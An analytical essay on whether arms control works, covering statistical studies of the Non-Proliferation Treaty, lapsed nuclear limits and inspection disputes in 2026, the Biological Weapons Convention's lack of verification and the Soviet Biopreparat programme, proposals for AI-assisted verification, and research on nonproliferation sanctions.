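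It is even harder to say how many nuclear weapons programmes the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. But his warning is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, and American security guarantees gave many allies another reason not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, used statistics to separate the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the effects of security threats, technical capacity and domestic politics. They analysed which states had a nuclear weapons programme, and then which of those states went on to possess the weapon. They found that members of the treaty were less likely to start a programme, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the international system as a whole.

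Both findings could hold even if the treaty had no effect, because states that never wanted the bomb had little reason not to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and all 80 join. Of the 20 that are tempted, ten join and ten stay out, and half of each group later starts a programme. Five of the 90 members (about 6%) then have programmes, compared with five of the ten non-members (50%). Members are about one-ninth as likely as non-members to seek the bomb, even though the treaty changed no state's behaviour in this example.

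In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this. They estimated each state's willingness to take on commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and controlled for it when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is probably the best statistical evidence in the treaty's favour, but a state can be willing to join treaties in general and still want a nuclear deterrent.

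The political scientist Jana von Stein had raised the same problem for treaties more broadly, arguing that they may screen for states already inclined to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't count against constraint. South Korea already had a nuclear weapons programme under way when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and gave the programme up under heavy American pressure. The treaty gave Washington a standard to hold its ally to, but the pressure seems to have mattered more. Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea also pursued nuclear weapons as members. Inspections most plausibly help by forcing a cheating state to work in secret, which slows it down and gives other governments time to act.

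### Do treaties in general work?

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) screened about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties, and combined the 82 that reported their results in enough detail. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, and humanitarian, maritime and security matters did not, at least not measurably.

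Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* also compared four features of treaty design: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better. If these results held for arms control, they would weaken the case for inspections, which are a form of oversight, and for treaties with nearly 200 members.

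But there is little evidence on security treaties. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the combined analysis covered only 53 treaties. That is an average of about nine for each of the six fields. The study grew out of public health research, and its protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of fields to compare, but not security. Few treaties have inspectors with powers like the IAEA's, so a result about oversight in general is weak evidence about those that do.

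The method Hoffman's team used also makes it hard to tell whether a treaty did little or the researchers had too little data. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which can be low in either case. This matters a great deal for nuclear weapons, because so few states have tried to build them. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance that a state starts a programme, from 0.4% to 0.2%. With 3,000 yearly observations of states outside the treaty and 3,000 of states in it, a researcher would expect about 12 new programmes in the first group and six in the second. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, the study would miss this large effect about seven times in ten. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues find that studies with too little statistical power are common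 in political science, and that experts greatly underestimate the problem.

Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, and suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit. Selection could also make enforcement look more effective than it is, since states that intend to comply are more willing to accept penalties. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties either failed or lacked rigorous study, but still conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That conclusion is too strong for arms control. The study gives some reason to want penalties in a new treaty, but it is very little evidence that nuclear safeguards don't work.

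### Violations and lapsed limits in late 2026

The last treaty limits on the American and Russian nuclear arsenals ended on 5 February 2026, when New START expired. The treaty had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and regular data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an American assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

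In September 2025 Russia offered to respect New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not replied when the treaty expired, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno argued the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when the United States faced threats from several, RFE/RL reported. The administration wants China to take part. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reports that Washington and Moscow have agreed to keep talking, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons.

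The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but Iran has largely shut out IAEA inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which reproduces a later IAEA report, records that the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety and that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November after the board passed another critical resolution.

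A second war began in February 2026. By June the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for about a year, and its board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand access, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but have had no access to other facilities. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It can therefore no longer rule out that Iran is building a bomb, though its finding doesn't prove that Iran is doing so.

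Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, according to Mehr News Agency's *ايران*. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that Iran, Russia and China have said full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats end. The war can't explain failures that began in 2019. But other governments may well conclude from the bombing that declaring a nuclear site doesn't protect it, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. North Korea, the only state to have left the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

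Syria's chemical weapons program shows how little inspectors can do about an incomplete declaration. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared 26 sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the program. The OPCW doubted Syria's account for years but made little progress until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

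In May 2026 inspectors working with Syria's new government found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria has recovered its treaty rights, which the other members partly suspended in 2021, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

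Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The following March, according to Britain, Russian operatives used the nerve agent Novichok in an attack in England that led to a woman's death. Russia denies this. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and of using riot control agents in Ukraine, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026, and Britain wants the OPCW to independently identify those responsible. By China's count, Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, and its current plan runs out in 2027, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026),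 a Chinese state media report.

### Why these inspections were possible

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than most because a bomb needs several kilograms of a scarce material that only a few kinds of plant can produce. The IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. A country can't easily hide a large reactor, but enrichment plants have been harder to find because centrifuges can be put underground or in an ordinary-looking building. Inspectors can also distinguish civilian from military use fairly easily by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a weapon typically uses about 90%.

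Chemical weapons only partly meet these conditions. An army needs thousands of tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war with it, along with factories and guarded depots, and the most lethal agents have almost no civilian use. The convention has been most successful against arsenals like these. But chlorine is cheap and common, and Assad's forces used it as a weapon after Syria had joined the convention. An assassin needs so little nerve agent that no inspection of industry is likely to find it.

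Both systems also rely on physical measurements that experts from rival countries can check for themselves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining the inside of a model don't yet give conclusive evidence of whether it will cause harm. This is a serious obstacle for a treaty that limits what AI models can do, but less so for one that limits computer chips, which inspectors can count.

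## A ban without inspectors: biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). It has almost as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no inspectors. One of the governments that drafted it later built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the treaty's own procedures did nothing to expose the programme.

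### A test of purpose

Members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that they cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as producing vaccines. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to spread germs or toxins. The treaty gave its first members nine months to destroy what they had or convert it to peaceful use. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of such weapons in war.

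Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion. According to Richard Guthrie's meeting report *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), the criterion keeps the ban relevant whatever science produces and covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. A list of forbidden agents would have gone out of date, and a state could have engineered something that wasn't on it.

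A ban based on purpose is hard to verify because an outsider can't see what a laboratory intends. The biological treaty has no schedules like those that chemical weapons inspectors use to decide where to look first. Two laboratories may keep the same pathogen in the same kind of freezer, one to test a vaccine and the other to prepare an attack, and only the second breaks the treaty. A very large quantity would be hard to justify as peaceful, but a small one could be for either purpose. The ban also doesn't mention research, and defending against a weapon can involve studying how an attacker would make it.

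The AI company Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2026, when it blocked suspicious requests to its Claude assistant. Prior reports that the requests included grant applications for "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that such work can also help prevent disease.

### Complaints and the veto

The treaty has no organisation beyond a small support unit inside the UN, which grew from three staff to four after 2022. The unit prepares meetings and circulates documents, but it cannot inspect anything or judge anyone. Each year members are supposed to report on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks whether the reports are true. By December 2025 a record 117 members had reported for that year, according to CBW Events (2025). That is about 62% of the membership.

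A member that suspects another of cheating can consult the other state, if necessary by calling a formal meeting of all members. The meeting decides by consensus, so the accused state can block any finding against it. The member can also complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. The Council may then open an investigation, and all members of the treaty have promised to cooperate. But any of the five states with a veto can stop an investigation of itself or an ally.

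Russia is the only state that has taken a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention to the UN Security Council. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. It first called a formal meeting in Geneva, which reached no finding. Delegations from 89 countries heard the American and Ukrainian replies there, according to Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*, which gives the accused side's account. In November Russia asked the Security Council for a commission of inquiry. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

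Russia's motion would have failed even without a veto, since it won only two of the nine votes it needed. The case also shows how the lack of an inspectorate hurts an innocent state. Ukraine could deny the charge and present documents, but it couldn't invite a standing team of neutral inspectors to examine the laboratories and publish a verdict.

The UN Secretary-General can investigate without the Security Council's permission if a state reports that somebody has used biological weapons. This power doesn't cover secret development or production, which is most of what the convention forbids.

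### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons for decades when the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. Soon afterwards the leadership expanded the work and, in 1973–74, founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise for medicines and vaccines. Military laboratories continued to work alongside it, and institutes under the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences contributed. At its peak, the program employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, by the highest estimates.

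Biopreparat was an effective disguise because its civilian work was real. Its institutes made medicines and published ordinary research, which gave them a reason to own the equipment and hire the microbiologists. Managers told many staff that the secret part of their work was defensive. Some factories held no weapons but stood ready to begin production if war seemed near, so an inspector looking for a stockpile there would have found nothing.

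In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They kept to this story for over a decade and persuaded some Western scientists. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

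Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American officials confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts denied everything and closed off some rooms, but the visitors left convinced that what they had seen made no sense for civilian work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail. That year Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

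Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to military laboratories. Since 2021 the United States has stated in its compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The Soviet case is the best evidence that an unverified promise may not restrain a state that wants the weapon. A state also has less reason to keep a promise when it can't see others keeping it. This probably affected the Soviet Union, where some officials reportedly assumed that the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, was cheating too.

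It is less clear whether inspectors would have caught the programme. Iraq hid its nuclear work at undeclared sites, but much of the Soviet biological programme was inside known institutes, so routine visits might well have reached the right buildings. However, a defector had revealed what the 1991 visitors should look for, and routine inspectors might not have had that help.

### The protocol that failed

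After the Cold War, the convention's members tried to add the missing inspections. A group of government experts studied 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that some, especially in combination, could strengthen confidence that members were complying. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

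Under his draft, states would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and asked for clarification where a declaration looked wrong. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a particular site or outbreak, which an elected council would have had to approve.

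In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said amendments could not save it. The United States had two main objections. It thought the inspections would rarely catch a cheat, because a state could hide illegal work inside legitimate facilities, and that a clean report might then create false confidence. It also feared that visits to biodefence laboratories could reveal which attacks the country was least able to stop, and that visits to companies could expose valuable commercial processes.

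Supporters of the protocol replied that it was meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive, which didn't require certainty of detection. They pointed out that chemical companies already underwent inspections, and that under the protocol hosts could have covered equipment and restricted access. Britain had held practice inspections at its own sites and concluded that the sites could protect commercial secrets. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then rejected the text partly because it was weak.

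The two American objections conflict, because almost any change that made the inspections more revealing would also have endangered more secrets. This is an unusually severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The worry about biodefence was sincere. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to learn how easily an enemy could do so. American officials considered this legal defensive research, but a foreign inspector might have considered it a violation.

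Letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans that autumn. At the review conference in December, the United States accused several countries by name of having biological weapons programmes. On the last day it demanded that members formally end the protocol negotiations. The others refused, and the conference adjourned for a year. The protocol might have failed anyway, since Iran and several developing countries wanted it to loosen export controls, a change Western governments would not accept.

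### Ninety-three per cent of a text

Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group had 60 working days over four years to cover seven topics, including compliance and verification. It decides only by consensus.

The group missed its first deadline. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the December 2025 session ended without a final report. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that the annual meeting of members that followed was scheduled for three days but lasted only one, after Russia raised procedural objections.

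Negotiators made more progress in 2026. About 60% of the draft had at least informal agreement at the start of the February session, and 93.5% did by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But every agreement is provisional until the whole text passes, so one state can still block all of it over a single paragraph. On the first day of the August session, delegates reopened several passages that they had already accepted informally.

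The draft would create two new bodies, one to give scientific advice and one to organise assistance between members. It would also create another working group on compliance and verification, to consider measures that might be legally binding. Nearly everyone wants this group, but delegations already disagree about its task. In February some insisted that only binding measures could work, while others wanted to combine them with voluntary ones. The United States proposed limiting verification to the core bans on making and keeping weapons, but others wanted it to cover every provision, including the promise to share biotechnology for peaceful use. In August the delegates settled most of the wording on what the group might discuss.

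The hardest dispute concerns trade. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, but exporting countries want to keep the final decision. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, though the United States also held up paragraphs on funding and on who should sit on the scientific body.

The working group's last session was set for 7–11 December 2026, with a review conference to follow in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group succeeded completely, there would be no inspectors soon. CBW Events (2025) sketches a timetable in which serious negotiations would begin only after the review conference five years later, in about 2032.

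### A verification system run by AI

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the US government had resisted verification since 2001. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it "a meaningful opportunity" for those who want a stronger treaty.

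Details have been scarce. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an observer who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no policy paper followed. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the idea in Geneva that December. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and trace the source of an outbreak. He mentioned verification only at the end and didn't connect it with AI. The speakers also avoided a question about how to keep confidence in such a system from eroding.

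AI could still help compare declarations with publications, purchases and satellite images, which is slow work for people. But violations are rare, so even an accurate system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose it examines 20,000 laboratories, ten of which are working on weapons. If it flags nine of those ten and only 1% of the others, it will flag about 209 laboratories in total. Somebody would then have to visit all 209 to find the nine, and the convention gives nobody the right to do so.

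*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, sensibly argues that AI can't create a verification regime that the convention's members haven't agreed to, but could build trust by improving how they collect and interpret information. There is less hope for a wider international agreement to stop people using AI to create biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for one as "disconnected from reality".

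### Can anyone verify biological work?

Those who doubt that inspectors could verify the ban point first to the material. Nuclear inspectors can look for eight missing kilograms of plutonium, but living organisms multiply, so a missing vial can matter as much as a missing tonne and a cheat needs no stockpile. They also argue that military uses of biotechnology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, that the technology is widely integrated into the civilian economy, and that a laboratory can clean its equipment before inspectors arrive.

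Those who think a ban on biological weapons can be verified say that inspectors should look for a weapons programme rather than a vial. A state that wants a usable weapon also needs tests, delivery systems, military plans, money and a cover story, and these have to stay consistent for years. UN inspectors in Iraq made progress this way when they found that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, a month before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. But the inspectors had powers that followed Iraq's military defeat, and few governments would grant such powers voluntarily.

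The value of verification seems to depend on who is cheating. Suppose that declarations, visits and intelligence together give a 10% chance each year of exposing an illegal project. A state that needs ten years to build an arsenal then has about a 65% chance of being exposed, which might well deter it, while a small group that needs one year has only a 10% chance. Verification could therefore be worth having against large state programmes, even if it did little to stop terrorists or a lone scientist. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

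The ban may have achieved something even without verification. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. In 1989 the director of the CIA told Congress that at least ten countries were working on such weapons. Recent American reports name two countries, Russia and North Korea, as having offensive programmes. The comparison is rough, because the two statements use different standards and intelligence agencies have been wrong before, notably about Iraq.

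The treaty isn't the only reason for this. Generals had practical reasons to dislike a weapon that acts slowly and may infect their own side, and the United States gave up its arsenal before the treaty existed. But no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons, and even the Soviet Union spent heavily to hide its own. The norm made cheating more costly and gave scientists like Pasechnik a clear reason to regard their work as a crime, though it took 15 years for one of them to reach the West.

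## Sanctions as punishment and as threat

Neither the nuclear nor the biological treaty sets a penalty for breaking it. Other governments have to decide whether to punish a violator, and when they want to avoid a war they usually choose economic sanctions. Two studies of the same 115 cases disagree about how often sanctions work. One puts the success rate at about a third, and the other at less than a twentieth. Neither counts the states that never started a project because they feared sanctions.

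### A third or a twentieth

A sanction meant to coerce succeeds if the target changes its policy, and one meant to constrain succeeds if it slows the target's programme. Either may also deter other states from imitating the target. Researchers mostly count policy changes because these leave the clearest record. To measure delay or deterrence, they would have to estimate how fast the programme would have gone, or know what other governments would have done, without the sanction.

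The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Its third edition draws on 174 case studies. For the second edition, in 1990, they scored 115 cases from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 40 cases as successes because the result was 9 or more, which required at least a 3 on both.

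Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reexamined the 40 successes with a stricter test and found that only five passed. The test required that the target had conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, that the sender had threatened or applied sanctions beforehand, and that there was no more credible explanation for the concession.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases | Example |
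|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigerian troops overran Biafra |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | The United States and Chile argued over the price of copper |
| Impossible to tell | 3 | South Africa both strangled Lesotho's economy and raided its territory |
| Sanctions worked | 5 | South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel |

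Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4%. It rises to 6% without the 30 cases that Pape thinks don't belong in the total, and to 9% if the three uncertain cases also count as successes. Hufbauer's team had reported its best results for attempts to destabilise a government, with 11 successes in 21 attempts. Pape accepts none of the 11, and attributes nine of them to coups, guerrillas, invasions or threats of force. Three of the five successes he accepts concerned small matters, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners.

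Pape's test suits his question of whether sanctions can replace military force, but it is less suitable for judging whether they can slow a technology. He excludes embargoes meant only to weaken an opponent's army or deny the opponent particular goods, because they aren't meant to change the opponent's mind. This removes most cases in which sanctions were used to constrain a target. He also tends to credit force when a target faced both sanctions and military pressure and gave way soon after a military threat. The looser standards have problems too. The political scientist David Baldwin counts harm to the target as at least partial success, so almost any sanction that hurts would qualify.

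### The states missing from the count

A low success rate may also result from what researchers call a selection effect. If a government expects sanctions to hurt more than its project is worth, it will usually give in at the threat or never start. Sanctions then fall mainly on governments that expected them and went ahead anyway. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) credits Daniel Drezner, among others, with this explanation for why sanctions seem to fail so often.

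In a hypothetical case, 100 states are tempted to build a forbidden weapon. The threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 proceed, and sanctions then stop two. The policy has stopped 82 of the 100 states, but the record of imposed sanctions shows only two successes in 20 attempts, or 10%. Nobody can observe that the other 80 were deterred. If they had never wanted the weapon, the record would be the same, but the policy would have stopped only two states.

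Morgan and a co-author, Anne Miers, had earlier turned the idea into a game in which a sender has already threatened a target:

1. The target yields or holds out.
2. If it holds out, the sender backs down or imposes sanctions.
3. If the sender imposes sanctions, the target yields or stands firm.

Weak targets would yield once sanctions began to hurt, while tough ones never would, and the sender can't tell them apart. A weak target therefore sometimes holds out in the hope that the sender will think it tough and back down. The sender has to impose sanctions some of the time, or every weak target would try this. When neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the share of imposed sanctions that work is

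success rate = *c* / (σ + (1 − β)*c*).

Here σ is what the sender gains if it gets its way, *c* is what it would lose from permanent sanctions, and β is the fraction of that loss it bears if the target yields after a while. With σ = 4, *c* = 1 and β = 0.5, the rate is 22%. If 80 of 100 targets are weak, about 74 yield to the threat. Of the 26 that hold out, six are weak and would yield to actual sanctions.

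The formula doesn't include the number of weak targets. If 90 of the 100 targets were weak, the threat alone would succeed about 87 times, and if 50 were weak, about 36 times, but imposed sanctions would work 22% of the time in both cases. If this model is right, the success rate of imposed sanctions is not evidence of how many states the threat has deterred.

However, the model may well be wrong. Morgan and Kobayashi tested several of its predictions, including that threats succeed more often when carrying them out would cost the sender little, and found no support for them. They concluded that senders and targets seem to take very little notice of each other. They still report that sanctions often work at the threat stage, so the evidence that threats work is stronger than the evidence for the model's explanation of why they work.

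### Before and after 1976

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller examined whether the threat of sanctions deters states from pursuing nuclear weapons. He combined a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions much more believable. Miller reasoned that if fear of sanctions matters, states that depend heavily on the United States should have become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after these laws passed.

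Miller found that since the late 1970s, the states that have started weapons programmes have been isolated ones with little to lose from American sanctions, and that sanctions rarely stopped a programme once it was under way. In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, he counts three successes in 22 cases, or 14%. In a roundtable on the book, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) generally accept that the threat of sanctions helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but raise several objections.

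One objection is that other things changed in the same decade. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so the comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly measure the treaty's effect. Julia Macdonald adds that the main exporters of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. In his statistical analysis, treaty membership and dependence on the United States each reduce the chance that a state seeks the bomb. He also argues that export controls should have restrained every buyer, so they can't explain why only states close to Washington stopped launching programmes.

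Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was consistent enough to deter anyone. Jimmy Carter waived the rules so that India could receive nuclear fuel, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's bomb programme while it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but thinks it was still much stronger than before. Macdonald's other criticism, that Miller mostly infers the threatened governments' fears from their behaviour, is harder to answer. Miller has good records of what American officials did but, as he concedes, few of what those governments thought.

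Miller's evidence makes it likely that the threat deterred some states, but it does not show how many. His statistics, like those on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, rest on very few weapons programmes. His results are also only partly about economic sanctions, because his measure of dependence includes military aid and the presence of American troops. An ally that fears invasion may care more about those than about exports.

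### What makes a threat work

In the book, Miller gives two conditions for sanctions to deter a state. The state must depend heavily on the country making the threat, and it must believe that country will act. He adds a third in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019): the state must believe that it can avoid sanctions by complying. A simple inequality shows how the three fit together. A state that weighs only these costs and benefits will hold back if

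(*p* − *r*) × *C* > *B*,

where *B* is the value of the weapon to the state and *C* is the damage that sanctions would do, which grows with dependence. The chance of sanctions if the state goes ahead is *p*, and the chance that it suffers them even if it complies is *r*. With *B* = 5, *C* = 10, *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, the left side is 8 and the state holds back. If *r* rises to 0.5, the left side falls to 4 and the state goes ahead. The sender would have to do twice as much damage to make up for its broken promise, and if *r* equals *p* no amount of damage is enough.

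South Korea met all three conditions. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a plant from France that would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States, which had troops in the country to defend it against the North, pressed it to drop the plan, as did Canada, which was selling it a reactor. South Korea cancelled the plant in 1976 and kept its alliance and its civilian nuclear programme. Hufbauer's team recorded no loss to South Korea's economy. Pape accepted the case as a success, but only because he lacked firm evidence for other explanations.

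Taiwan depended on the United States at least as much, but gave in less completely. Hufbauer's team counted the American pressure of 1976 as a success, while Pape counted it as a failure because Taiwan broke its promise to stop reprocessing. In his dissertation, Miller (2014) treats Taiwan as a state that had underestimated the risk of sanctions, so a credible threat could still change its mind. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the threats all along and hoped to keep its work secret, or expected the United States to abandon it regardless of what Taiwan did. The programme ended only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America, so whether the case counts as a success depends largely on the period considered.

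Libya had much less to lose. American sanctions dated from the 1980s, and the UN had added its own in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie. Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. He wanted relief from sanctions, and Martin Indyk, an American diplomat, later wrote that Libyan envoys had offered to give up chemical weapons as early as 1999. But Qaddafi announced the decision nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, and shortly after Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. By Pape's third test, Libya therefore doesn't count as a success for sanctions. In 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarmament had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless.

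### North Korea waits it out

North Korea has responded to offers at least as much as to threats. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Bill Clinton's administration threatened to seek UN sanctions. Under a 1994 agreement between the two countries, according to *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), North Korea stopped producing plutonium and readmitted inspectors in return for fuel oil, two reactors less suited to making bombs and first steps toward diplomatic recognition. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. During that time North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the United States fell behind with its deliveries. Miller stresses that the American delays came first. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device four years later.

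The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week and tightened them repeatedly. From 2016 it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron and other goods. By mid-2019 North Korea nevertheless had nearly three dozen nuclear weapons. Millar and colleagues attribute its ability to withstand the sanctions to front companies, theft by hackers and lax enforcement by China, which accounts for over 80% of its foreign trade. Although North Korea depends heavily on China, China isn't the country threatening it with sanctions. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations.

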